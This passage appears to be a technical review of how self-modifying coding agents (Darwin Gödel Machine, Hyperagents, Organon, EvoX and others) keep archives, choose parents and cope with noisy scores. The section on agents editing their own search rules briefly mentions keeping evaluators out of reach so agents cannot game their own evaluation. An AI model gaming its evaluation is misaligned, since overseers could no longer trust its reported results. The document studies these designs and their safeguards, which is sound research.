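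### The same ablation with repeated runs

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues again removed the archive from a self-modifying agent, this time running each version five times. Each run lasted 100 iterations and covered two tasks: predicting whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

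| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed procedure for making edits | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The full system did significantly better than the version without an archive on both tasks. The confidence intervals come from resampling only five runs, so an interval for the median would normally stretch from the worst run to the best. If that is true here, every run of the full system beat every run without an archive, although the closest runs of the two versions were only 0.03 apart on paper review and 0.007 apart on robotics.

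Much of the gap between 0.710 and 0.0 comes from whether a run ended with an agent that could format its answers, and less of it from how well that agent judged papers. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format, and a median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five runs without an archive also finished at 0.0. If half of the papers were accepted, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5.

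The scoring also penalized bad edits unusually heavily. An agent that failed a short initial test on either task received zeros for the remaining attempts on both. An edit that broke the robotics code could therefore ruin the score of an agent that reviewed papers well, and a system without an archive would have to continue from that agent.

The main experiments in *Hyperagents* give firmer evidence for keeping an archive than those from the Darwin Gödel Machine because they were repeated. However, they had no version that always picked the best-scoring parent, so they don't show whether developing weaker agents helped.

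The robotics task does include a small example of narrowing. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking. The held-out test asked for a reward that would maximise the height of the robot's torso. Standing tall is an obvious solution, but jumping is better. Agents from the full system almost always got the robot to jump. Agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand for these tasks often only got it to stand tall, although that system also kept an archive. Its median score was 0.348, not significantly below the full system's 0.372.

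*Hyperagents* also changed the rule for picking parents, which matters once agents score well above 0.5. Under the original rule, a childless agent scoring 0.8 is only about twice as likely to be picked as a childless one scoring 0.5. *Hyperagents* replaces the fixed 0.5 in the formula with the average of the three best scores. If that average is 0.8, the stronger agent is more than ten times as likely to be picked as the weaker one. This keeps the search focused on good agents as scores rise, but old, weak ones are picked less often.

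In repeated runs with the same settings as the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same 50 Polyglot tasks, the *Hyperagents* system had a median of 0.340 and an interval from 0.300 to 0.380. The always-best version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.300, at the bottom of that interval. The three repeats of the original system were higher and closer together, which counts in its favour, but the earlier ablation's single run per version can't settle a difference of 8 points.

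### Why a weak parent can be worth keeping

Always picking the best scorer makes sense if a high score predicts good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang and colleagues tested this on finished searches by comparing the score the search had used to judge each agent with the best score any of its descendants reached. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. In SICA, it was 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounts for between 8% and 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

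Their own system judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The ideal measure would be the score of the best agent that the clade will eventually contain, which they call clade metaproductivity (CMP). Nobody can know that during the search, so the system estimates it from the share of tests that the clade has passed so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

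Suppose agent X passed 10 of 20 tests and each of its three children passed 8 of 20. The clade of X passed 34 of 80, or 42.5%. Agent Y passed 6 of 20, but its two children passed 11 and 13 of 20, so the clade of Y passed 30 of 60, or 50%. Y has the higher estimate even though it did worse than X on its own tests.

This estimate correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant from the estimate. These correlations give more weight to agents with many tests. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444, while the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.873.

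The Darwin Gödel Machine cuts a parent's weight to a tenth once it has nine working children, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine raises a parent's clade estimate if it has nine good ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore favours weak agents whose descendants do well, but does little for weak agents whose descendants are also weak. If a weak agent has no children yet, its estimate rests on its own few tests, so a stepping stone gets credit for its descendants only after the search has picked it at least once.

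A childless agent can get its first turn as parent by chance. For each agent, the system draws a random value from a distribution centred near the pass rate of the agent's clade, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The distribution is wider for clades with fewer tests. At the start of the search, a childless agent that has passed 3 of 10 tests has about a 13% chance of drawing a higher value than an agent whose clade has passed 50 of 100. The distributions narrow as the budget is spent, and when a tenth of it remains, that chance is below 0.1%.

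With 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on SWE-bench and 30.5% on Polyglot, about two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark. It used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Much of that reduction probably comes from testing agents one task at a time and running edits and tests in parallel, rather than from how the system chooses parents.

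Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that every edit uses the same amount of the budget. It doesn't cover the estimated CMP that a real system has to rely on.

### Best scorers and best improvers

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) used four pools of four parent agents, one pool for each combination of two benchmarks and two scaffolds. One benchmark has banking customer-service tasks and the other has coding tasks in a terminal. Within a pool, each parent came from a different self-improvement method. Every parent, strong or weak, produced three children through the same editing procedure, and the researchers tested parents and children eight times on 20 or 27 held-out tasks. In all four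 pools, the highest-scoring parent was not the one whose children improved most on average.

Chance alone could easily produce this result. If scores were unrelated to improvement, the best scorer would miss the top spot in all four pools about 32% of the time. The comparison also works against high scorers because the study measures improvement from the parent's own score, so a parent that scored well partly through luck will tend to have children that seem to fall back. The experiment is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the best scorer is nearly always the best one to modify.

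A search also needs to find the best child, which may not come from the parent whose children improve on it most. A parent at 70% whose children gain 2 points is more useful right away than one at 40% whose children gain 20. The weaker parent becomes more useful only if its descendants keep improving, and a test with one generation of children can't show whether they would. Across the pools in this study, the largest average improvement for any parent's children ranged from −2.0 to 19.6 points, so in one pool every parent's children were worse than the parent on average.

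Wang and colleagues also checked how often the selection rules from *Hyperagents* and two other systems would have picked the best improver. Random choice would pick it 25% of the time. On the coding tasks, the rules averaged 59.5% with one scaffold and 55.7% with the other. On the customer-service tasks, they averaged 17.5% and 8.8%. The difference between the benchmarks may be chance, since each had two pools. Editing an agent is itself a coding task, but that can't explain the difference, because the same outside procedure edited every parent.

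Weaker agents also have to get into the archive before a search can develop them. In a replay of earlier searches, the original admission rules kept the best available agent in 15 of 16 cases. A stricter rule, which required a higher average score and few losses on individual tasks, kept it in only 6. The original rules had an advantage because they kept more agents. When Wang and colleagues corrected for that, the stricter rule did worse with one scaffold and better with the other. With the second scaffold, it sometimes kept only a starting agent that happened to be the best.

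Older versions of an agent may be worth keeping for what they can do. Each of the sixteen evolved agents in the study failed between two and ten tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once in eight tries. Some of these losses are due to luck, but an agent with a higher average score can't always do everything its ancestor could.

One result in *Beneath the Surface* favours picking the best scorer. The improved method that the researchers designed from their findings had the highest average success rate in all four settings. It always picks the agent with the best validation score and considers lost tasks only to break ties. The researchers also changed how the method diagnoses failures, makes edits and admits agents, so its success is only weak evidence for that selection rule. It does show that a system can perform well without deliberately developing weaker parents, at least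 over 20 generations.

### Using the archive as evidence

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent works from its own code and logs, so if one branch develops a useful tool, the others have to reinvent it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets branches learn from each other by pooling the past edits, task logs and test results of two parents at a time. Each parent then uses the pooled material to produce its own child.

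The system also picks parents partly for being different. It records which test tasks each agent has solved and compares these records. The distance between two agents is 0 if they solved exactly the same tasks and 1 if they solved none in common. As in novelty search, an agent's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours, in this case four of them. The two agents with the highest values of

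$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i\sqrt{\mathrm{nov}(i)}$$

become the parents, where αᵢ is again the share of tasks solved. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks outranks one that solves 50% if it is more than about 2.8 times as novel.

This rule handles near-copies better than counting children does. In the earlier example, if the ten copies of the A agent solved the same tasks, each would have a novelty of 0 and the system would pass over them. The descriptor still can't distinguish two strategies that solve the same tasks, and an agent that gets lucky on a few tasks can look different from its own copy.

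When both systems produced the same number of new agents, the group system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and 68.3%. The SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, since 56.7% corresponds to 34 tasks out of 60 but to no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% corresponds to 355 out of 500 but to no whole number out of 60. The systems also differ in both how they choose parents and how they share experience, so the comparison doesn't show what the novelty term contributes.

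The history of individual tools gives more direct evidence for sharing. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool improvements that drove progress. The best agent from the group system had eight of them, and the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. Other branches preserved in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive had already explored the four missing tools, but its best agent never benefited from them.

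Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in agents and measured how long repairs took. An agent paired with a healthy relative needed 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5 for an agent working alone. The healthy relative evidently sped up repairs, but any system with an archive could instead abandon the broken agent and continue from the healthy one.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence used for each edit. An edit can still start from a single failure, but the system can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at a task that the agent failed.

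Comparisons like these can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a task depends on eight parts of an agent and one of them is broken. After one failure, any of the eight could be the cause. If the same fault also makes the agent fail a second task that shares only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of those two. If the failures had different causes, the comparison could point to the wrong part. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, comparisons make a successful repair more likely if the evidence is sound.

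With a budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits, the system reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% with the same budget. On a Polyglot set of about the same size, the system scored 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 77.9%. The Polyglot ablations removed one kind of comparison at a time.

| Version | Polyglot |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of comparison | 93.2% |
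| Without comparing tasks | 79.7% |
| Without comparing lineages | 74.6% |
| Neither (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |

Removing the comparison between lineages lowered performance by 18.6 points, which suggests that separate lineages hold useful information. Oddly, each kind of comparison alone did about as well as having neither, but the two together added 15 points. They may reinforce each other, or the best run may have been lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches and tested only one budget.

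Sharing may also reduce the diversity it depends on. The best agent in the group system had 17 ancestors and the five best together had 18, so they came from almost the same ancestors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent had 9 ancestors and the five best together had 16. Some of this difference follows from the design, because each child in the group system learns from two parents. The merged lineages produced better agents in these runs but left fewer independent lineages to return to if the shared design had a flaw.

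## Comparisons with simple search, and the effect of noisy scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations can't show whether a much simpler search would have done as well for the same money. When researchers made that comparison for program search, simple methods usually did about as well as more complex ones. But those simple methods don't choose parents by score, so they avoid one of the main causes of convergence on a single strategy.

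### Sampling against evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two methods that each fit in a single file of code. In independent sampling, a language model answers the same prompt up to 2,000 times, and the search keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, each prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation, along with their scores. After ten generations, the search restarts from scratch.

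They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, which has an archive, islands and dozens of settings. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and had $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. All three found the same value on two problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four and lost on three.

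Because the experiments were expensive, the nine comparisons use only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. ShinkaEvolve's results can vary a lot between runs, so a second run per problem could have changed several of the nine outcomes. In a separate test on circle packing, it reached its best result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt like the one used in the main comparison. The comparison was fair to ShinkaEvolve in other respects, since the researchers tuned its settings and Robert Lange, one of its creators, helped with the runs.

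The paper also covers programming contests with hard optimisation problems, where each method could write 50 programs, and machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. The table shows how many problems each simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system on.

| Problems | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in mathematics | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
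| 10 from programming contests | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

One explanation Gideoni and colleagues suggest for the contest results is that ShinkaEvolve builds each program on earlier ones, so it may get stuck on a poor approach. That would be premature convergence, but they didn't test this explanation. Independent sampling did badly in the machine learning competitions, probably because good entries there come from improving earlier ones.

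### A better question helped more than a better search

One of the nine problems is to find a function that minimizes a certain quantity. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523, and every search method lowered this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the setup to allow the function more terms, and rescaled it to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, so the change in setup gained about twenty times as much as the search had.

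The old setup excluded the better functions, so no archive could have preserved them. A person also had to notice and remove the restriction.

### Scaffolds that looked better than they were

The experiment closest to self-modification searched for scaffolds that help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer competition mathematics questions. The search tested each scaffold three times on 30 questions. The scaffolds that scored best then scored more than 10 points lower on the next year's questions. Simple majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, dropped only about 5 points.

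The researchers then retested the winning scaffolds ten times. A run with ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run with the scaffold from independent sampling, so neither was clearly better. Majority voting, which involves no search, beat both on the new questions.

Random variation in the scores explains much of this. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to 0.5 points takes more than 60 repetitions. With only three, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. If a search tested 50 equally good scaffolds with three repetitions each, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average, and the search would select that scaffold by chance.

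### What the baselines leave untested

Neither simple method selects parents by score. Independent sampling has no parents, and sequential sampling draws them at random from the programs that work. A weak strategy therefore can't die out the way strategy B did, though both methods can still lose variety if the model keeps proposing the same idea.

The results are therefore stronger evidence against complex search methods than against diversity. Sequential sampling resembles an archive method in some ways, since it develops mediocre programs and restarts regularly. A direct test of diversity would compare an archive with a hill climber that uses the same model, prompt and budget.

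### Archives against greedy selection

*HyEvo* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came close to that test. Its system evolves workflows that combine calls to a language model with ordinary code. Each of its two islands has a MAP-Elites grid that sorts workflows by number of steps and the share of steps that call the model. After 40 iterations on a set of mathematics problems, the full system reached a validation accuracy of 80.67%, and a version with greedy selection reached 78.99%.

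These percentages fit a validation set of 119 questions, which would make the gap two questions. Xu and colleagues report the same pattern on the test set, but they show only one curve per version. The grid also supplies an example from a different cell for each prompt, so removing the grid changes both the prompts and which workflows are kept.

*HELIX* (Su, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's weights while the model searches for programs. It favours programs that no other program beats on both score and diversity. To measure diversity, it converts each program to a vector with a pretrained language model and compares that vector with its nearest neighbours. On circle packing, a version that selected only by score settled early on a narrow set of solutions and finished well below the full system. Versions that selected at random or only for diversity kept more variety, but their results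 varied widely between rounds and also ended below the full system's.

This is better evidence for combining score and diversity than for diversity alone. Selection in HELIX also determines which programs the model trains on, so an agent with frozen weights may not get the same benefit.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) kept the archive and changed its descriptor. The full version sorts programs into about 50 cells by six structural features, such as loop nesting and the number of comparisons. A weaker version uses only code length and a default diversity measure from OpenEvolve. A third version keeps the six features but omits the deliberately different programs that LEVI normally starts with, which also help place its cells.

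The task in Spot Scheduling is to decide when to run a job on cheap machines that may be withdrawn and when to pay for reliable ones. The task in Transaction Scheduling is to find an order of database operations that avoids conflicts. The table gives the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last column gives the effective number of algorithm families in the final Spot Scheduling archives, calculated from Tanveer's counts using Ran and colleagues' measure.

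| Version | Transaction Scheduling | Spot Scheduling | Effective families (Spot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 68.3 (67.4–69.7) | 50.2 (49.6–50.7) | 3.3 |
| Weaker descriptor | 68.0 (67.9–68.1) | 45.2 (42.3–49.3) | 3.1 |
| No varied starting set | 62.8 (60.0–65.4) | 42.3 (42.2–42.5) | 4.1 |

The descriptor made no real difference on Transaction Scheduling, where every stored program belonged to one broad family. On Spot Scheduling, which has several workable families, the weaker descriptor lowered scores by 5 points on average, although its best run came close to the full version's worst run.

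Tanveer attributes the loss to a collapse in diversity, but the family counts only weakly support this. The weaker descriptor left almost as many effective families as the full one, and the version with the most families scored worst. The counts combine three runs, so they could hide a loss of diversity within a single run. They also come from clustering the text of the programs, which reflects strategy imperfectly. Varied starting programs mattered more than the descriptor on both tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that an archive depends on what the model supplies.

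Another LEVI experiment compared two ways of generating programs, both with the same kind of archive. On a task that balances work between processors, a small model working alone stalled at a score of about 57.2 in all three runs, and its best programs were structurally identical. When about a tenth of the requests went to a larger model, with instructions to invent a different kind of algorithm, the average score rose to 63.9.

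### Three evolution frameworks on one problem

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) gave three open frameworks the same task, writing a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA where particular proteins bind. The frameworks, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, all maintain varied populations of programs. Smith scored the resulting programs on held-out data for 53 proteins. The score is the chance that a program ranks a real binding sequence above a control, so random guessing would score 0.5.

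OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve reached 0.862, and ShinkaEvolve reached between 0.852 and 0.856. The best of 197 independent samples scored higher, at 0.876. A version of CodeEvolve with extra text in its prompt produced the best program, which scored 0.882, but repeated runs didn't reproduce its lead.

The comparison is rough because the methods had different budgets. The result shows that sampling can produce a program as good as those from evolution. But the best independent sample had only a middling score on the data available during the search, so someone choosing by that score would have passed it over.

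Good programs became harder to recognise as the searches went on. Programs that reached nearly perfect scores during the search got only 0.58 to 0.60 on the held-out data or found no patterns, while programs from the middle of the same runs did well. Independent sampling showed the same weakness in one of two pools of samples, where picking the top scorer from more samples gave worse held-out results because the highest-scoring program did well only on the search data. Repeating the test would probably have given such a program the same misleading score.

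### How noise fills an archive with false elites

More repetitions do help when a score is wrong by chance. A false elite is a candidate that holds its place in an archive because of a lucky test. Suppose that every agent in one cell of a MAP-Elites grid has a true solve rate of 50%, and each takes one test of 60 tasks. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. After 20 such agents have been tested, the stored one has a recorded score of about 62% on average. A better agent, with a true solve rate of 56%, then has only about a one-in-six chance of replacing it.

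Hill climbing has the same problem with its one stored agent. A grid can have a false elite in every cell, and if the search picks cells at random, each false elite becomes a parent as often as a real one.

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue et al., 2026) reports a likely example of a score inflated by luck, from a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding problems. Each agent attempted each of 15 tasks once. The best agent from 15 generations scored 73.3%, but only 53.3% when retested. If all 15 agents had a 53.3% chance of solving each task, the highest score among them would average about 75%, so the search may have found no improvement.

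HarnessBank itself evolves scaffolds and sorts them by the part that an edit changes and the failure it is meant to fix. A new scaffold has to pass several checks before it can enter the archive. The most important one compares it with its parent on the same tasks and computes

$$z = \frac{\bar\delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where δ̄ is the average difference in score per task, s is the standard deviation of those differences and n is the number of tasks. The new scaffold passes if z is at least 1.96. An edit that changes nothing has about a 2.5% chance of passing, compared with nearly 50% if a higher average were enough.

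Luo and colleagues removed this check in an experiment on terminal tasks. The final scaffold still scored 45.4%, but two false elites entered the archive, including one whose new code never ran. Without a further confirmation step, three false elites entered and the final score fell by 1.6 points. The full system stopped after ten rounds because its archive no longer changed. Both weakened versions kept recording false improvements until they reached the 20-round limit.

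Strict checks also exclude useful candidates. On a test with 26 tasks, a gain of 5.1 points produced a z of only 0.78, so a real improvement of that size would usually fail the check. HarnessBank also always uses its best scaffold as the parent. Its archive keeps different ways of improving on that scaffold, but a candidate that scores below its parent can't enter, even if its descendants might score higher.

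One way to protect weak candidates without trusting lucky scores is to admit candidates freely and retest only those that seem best. Gideoni and colleagues did this with independently sampled scaffolds. They estimate that retesting the top fifth costs half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly. The scaffold they found this way performed about as well as majority voting over ten answers.

Retesting may also change which stored version looks best. On GDPval, a set of professional knowledge tasks, one HarnessBank scaffold ranked below the winner in training but had the highest test score. It gained 11.5 points over the starting scaffold, compared with the winner's 9.2. The figures are consistent with a test of 58 tasks with three attempts each, so the difference would be four successes in 174 attempts, which is too small to show which scaffold is better. Storing both scaffolds at least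 allows them to be tested again, which isn't possible if the search keeps only its winner.

HarnessBank provides only indirect evidence that archives help, because Luo and colleagues never removed the archive itself. They point out that most of their final scaffolds combine ideas from more than one cell, but a greedy search might have collected the same ideas one after another.

### When an archive should pay

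An archive uses part of the budget on versions that aren't the current best. This makes sense if the problem is deceptive and the run is long enough. For example, suppose a better strategy takes two changes, and the model makes each of them in one edit in 100. The archive picks at random among its 20 occupied cells. The table gives the chance of finding the strategy.

| Edits | Hill climbing, if the first change raises the score | Hill climbing, if it lowers the score | Archive, in either case |
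|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 3% | 1% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 39% | 71% |

If the first change helps, hill climbing keeps it and soon finds the second. If the first change hurts, hill climbing has to make both changes in a single edit, which happens once in 10,000 tries. The archive keeps the version with only the first change, but it gives each version only one turn in 20. In this example, the archive overtakes hill climbing after about 1,100 edits.

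The archive's advantage also depends on its descriptor. If the half-finished version lands in the same cell as the higher-scoring original, the archive discards it. The search then has to make both changes at once, using only a twentieth of its turns, and its chance of success after 5,000 edits falls from 71% to about 2%. A false elite in the half-finished version's cell could have the same effect. An archive should therefore help when the problem is deceptive, the budget is long, the scores are reliable and the descriptor tracks strategy.

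Few of the experiments meet all of these conditions. HyEvo ran for 40 iterations and the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80, which is probably too short for an archive to help the search much in crossing such a dip. In runs this short, any benefit more likely comes from recovering after bad edits or giving the model varied examples. HELIX ran longer, with 80 rounds of training and 16 answers to each prompt, and its score-only version did fall behind on circle packing.

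Gideoni and colleagues expect simple methods to remain competitive at much larger budgets. They cite work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment searching for mathematical proofs and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve. A larger budget doesn't make a problem deceptive, though, so an archive would add little at any budget if good ideas score well from the start.

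## What agents do when they can edit their own search rules

In most self-improving systems, people write the rules for storing old versions and choosing parents, and the agent can't change them. An agent that could edit everything could delete its archive or make the current best version the only parent. A few experiments have let agents or language models edit some of these rules. The rewritten rules usually kept some exploration, but none of the experiments measured how many strategies survived.

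### What stays out of the agent's reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent can rewrite its own tools, prompts and workflow, but Zhang and colleagues kept the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the benchmark outside the code it edits. Every archived agent has a nonzero chance of becoming a parent, so no edit can completely shut out a lineage. That chance can be tiny, though. Among agents with no children, one that solves no tasks has about 1/75 of the selection weight of one that solves half of them.

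In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also let agents edit the procedure that proposes changes, including its memory, its control flow and how often it calls the model. Agents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, parent selection. The researchers say they fixed these parts for safety, to keep runs comparable and to reduce the risk of agents gaming their own evaluation.

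Even when the rule for choosing parents is fixed, an agent may be able to change other parts of the search. One hyperagent wrote a schedule into its own instructions, telling it to consider fundamental changes when more than five iterations remained, and to fix bugs and make only conservative edits when two or fewer remained. This changed the mutation operator but not parent selection. The change was reasonable for the end of a run, but the same kind of edit could narrow a search much earlier.

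### Hyperagents that choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment in *Hyperagents*, agents could also rewrite the rule for selecting parents, which initially chose them at random. Zhang and colleagues compared this setup with random selection throughout and with their own handcrafted rule, running each version five times. The table gives average test scores on paper review and robotics, with 95% confidence intervals. The starting agent scored 0.030.

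| Parent selection | Test score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Handcrafted | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The intervals probably range from the worst run to the best. If so, the worst run with the handcrafted rule did worse than every random run.

In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a variant of the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried options:

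$$\text{score}(i) = \hat\alpha_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Here α̂ᵢ is the agent's normalised benchmark score, nᵢ is its number of children, N is the total number of children in the archive, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Later versions chose parents at random, with odds that depended on their scores, or added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents. Several runs raised c by 40% when the scores in the archive became too similar.

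Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rules fell short of the handcrafted one because they were complicated and sensitive to their settings. In the UCB formula, for example, changing c can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose N is 20, one agent has a normalised score of 1.0 and nine children, and another has a score of 0.4 and no children. The first agent ranks higher when c is 0.4, but the second ranks higher when c is 0.6.

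The agents added exploration bonuses without being told to, which is mildly reassuring. But they started from random selection, which ignores scores, so any rule that used scores was more selective than the one it replaced. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether agents would weaken a rule that already protected variety. Upper confidence bound (UCB) selection also appeared within the first few iterations, before the runs had produced much evidence about which rules work, so the model was probably recalling a textbook method.

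The design may also favour rules that select parents only from their own branch. The newest agent chooses the next parent, and that parent's child makes the following choice, using the selection code it inherited unless the edit changed it. A rule that selects only from its own branch therefore stays in use, while one that selects more widely will eventually pick a parent with a different rule. If a wide rule has a 10% chance per iteration of picking a parent with a single-branch rule, it has only a 12% chance of still being in use after 20 iterations. This effect is inferred from the procedure. Zhang and colleagues did not measure it, and later edits could reverse it.

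### Organon

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent much more control. The agent directs other language-model workers that write candidate programs. Between batches, it can rewrite how it picks parents, which candidates survive, what it remembers, how it diagnoses problems and how it carries out its own revisions. The official scoring program and the budget of 100 candidates stay fixed, and the record of past candidates persists through every revision. They ran the agent once on each of 21 tasks, including programming contests, GPU kernels and mathematical constructions.

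The agent changed parent selection in 19 of the 21 runs. In most runs, it replaced the original rule, which picked parents in proportion to their scores, because the scores were too close together for that rule to favour good candidates much. On one task, the starting program scored 9,259 and the final one 9,489, so the original rule would have picked the final program only 2.5% more often.

On a task about planning a cleaning route, the agent first concentrated its search on the best candidate and then spread it out. It calculated that its rule picked the best candidate about 27% of the time and raised this to about 58%. Six of the eight attempts that followed started from a top candidate that had stopped improving, and all six scored worse than that candidate. The agent then multiplied each candidate's weight by 0.3 for every time it had been chosen in the last four selections, so a candidate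 chosen all four times kept less than 1% of its weight.

After 20 attempts without improvement, the next batch made progress by combining ideas from two lines. Three ancestors of the final program had scored below their own parents, so they were probably stepping stones.

On a task about dividing items by weight, six workers started at once, before the system had recorded any children. A rule that favoured the best parent without children therefore sent five of seven attempts to the same parent, and none of them improved on it. The agent then began to count children still in progress and divided each parent's selection weight by 1 + 0.7n, where n is its number of children, so a parent with five children keeps 22% of its original weight. The agent applied this rule to the top four candidates and reserved 15% of choices for the rest of the population.

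On a GPU kernel task, the agent moved in the opposite direction, from favoring diversity to favoring the leader. It initially gave structurally unusual candidates up to 1.75 times the normal weight. It later removed this bonus and gave the leader 2.5 times the normal weight, because only the leader's line was still improving. The final kernel was faster than those from the three comparison systems, so concentrating on the leader did no obvious harm.

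Some of the agent's rules contained serious errors. On the weight-dividing task, one survival rule kept the five weakest candidates and dropped the strongest. After correcting the rule, the agent restored a dropped candidate that was still in the record, and that candidate became an ancestor of the winner.

Organon beat EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on all ten programming-contest tasks with the same main model and limit on candidates. It lost to EvoX and ShinkaEvolve on two of three mathematical tasks. Runs made a median of 11 revisions to many parts of the agent, and Ahmed and colleagues don't claim to know which ones helped. The results support letting the agent adapt its whole method, but they provide little evidence about parent selection in particular.

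### Judging a rule too soon

Whether an agent keeps a rule that preserves variety probably depends on when it judges the rule. Suppose rule X refines the best program and raises its score by 0.01 every ten edits. Rule Y develops a weaker program, whose score doesn't change for 30 edits and then rises by 0.20 in the next ten. An agent that compares the rules after ten edits would drop Y, although after 40 edits Y would have gained 0.20 and X only 0.04.

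Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, built a system with this kind of short horizon. A language model rewrites the rules for choosing parents and requesting edits, while a fixed outer procedure decides when to replace them. The procedure judges each rule over a window of W edits, equal to 10% of the budget:

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}}-s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

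where the two values of s are the best scores at the start and end of the window. Rule Y would get a J of 0 in each of its first three windows. It would be unlikely to last that long, because the model writes a new rule whenever the gain in a window is too small.

In practice, this procedure didn't lock the search into greedy selection. In a case study on filtering a noisy signal, the search started with random selection and switched at iteration 20 to refining the best program, but this produced no breakthrough. At iteration 40, it began to draw parents from different score levels and from programs that were good at different objectives, and the best score soon rose by 0.119. A UCB rule with larger edits then added 0.056, and smaller refinements added 0.022. The final score was 34.1% higher than with random selection throughout.

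EvoX can replace greedy rules too once they stop producing gains, and it never deletes old candidates, so a later rule can return to them. But it credits each gain entirely to the rule in force at the time, even if the gain builds on programs that an earlier rule collected. The case study doesn't show whether EvoX would keep a rule whose benefits take several windows to appear.

Evolution can fail in the same way. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied digital organisms whose mutation rates could evolve. On rugged landscapes, which have many peaks separated by valleys, natural selection did not produce the rate that was best in the long run. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a high rate harms a lineage immediately, while the benefits may come much later.

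Longer trials can favour variety even when only the score counts. In *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, Faldor, Lange and Cully (2025) trained a neural network to decide which candidates survive. One version learned only from the best scores reached in runs of 256 generations. On a simulated walking robot, it still kept about 40% as much novelty as MAP-Elites, while a standard genetic algorithm kept less than 10% as much.

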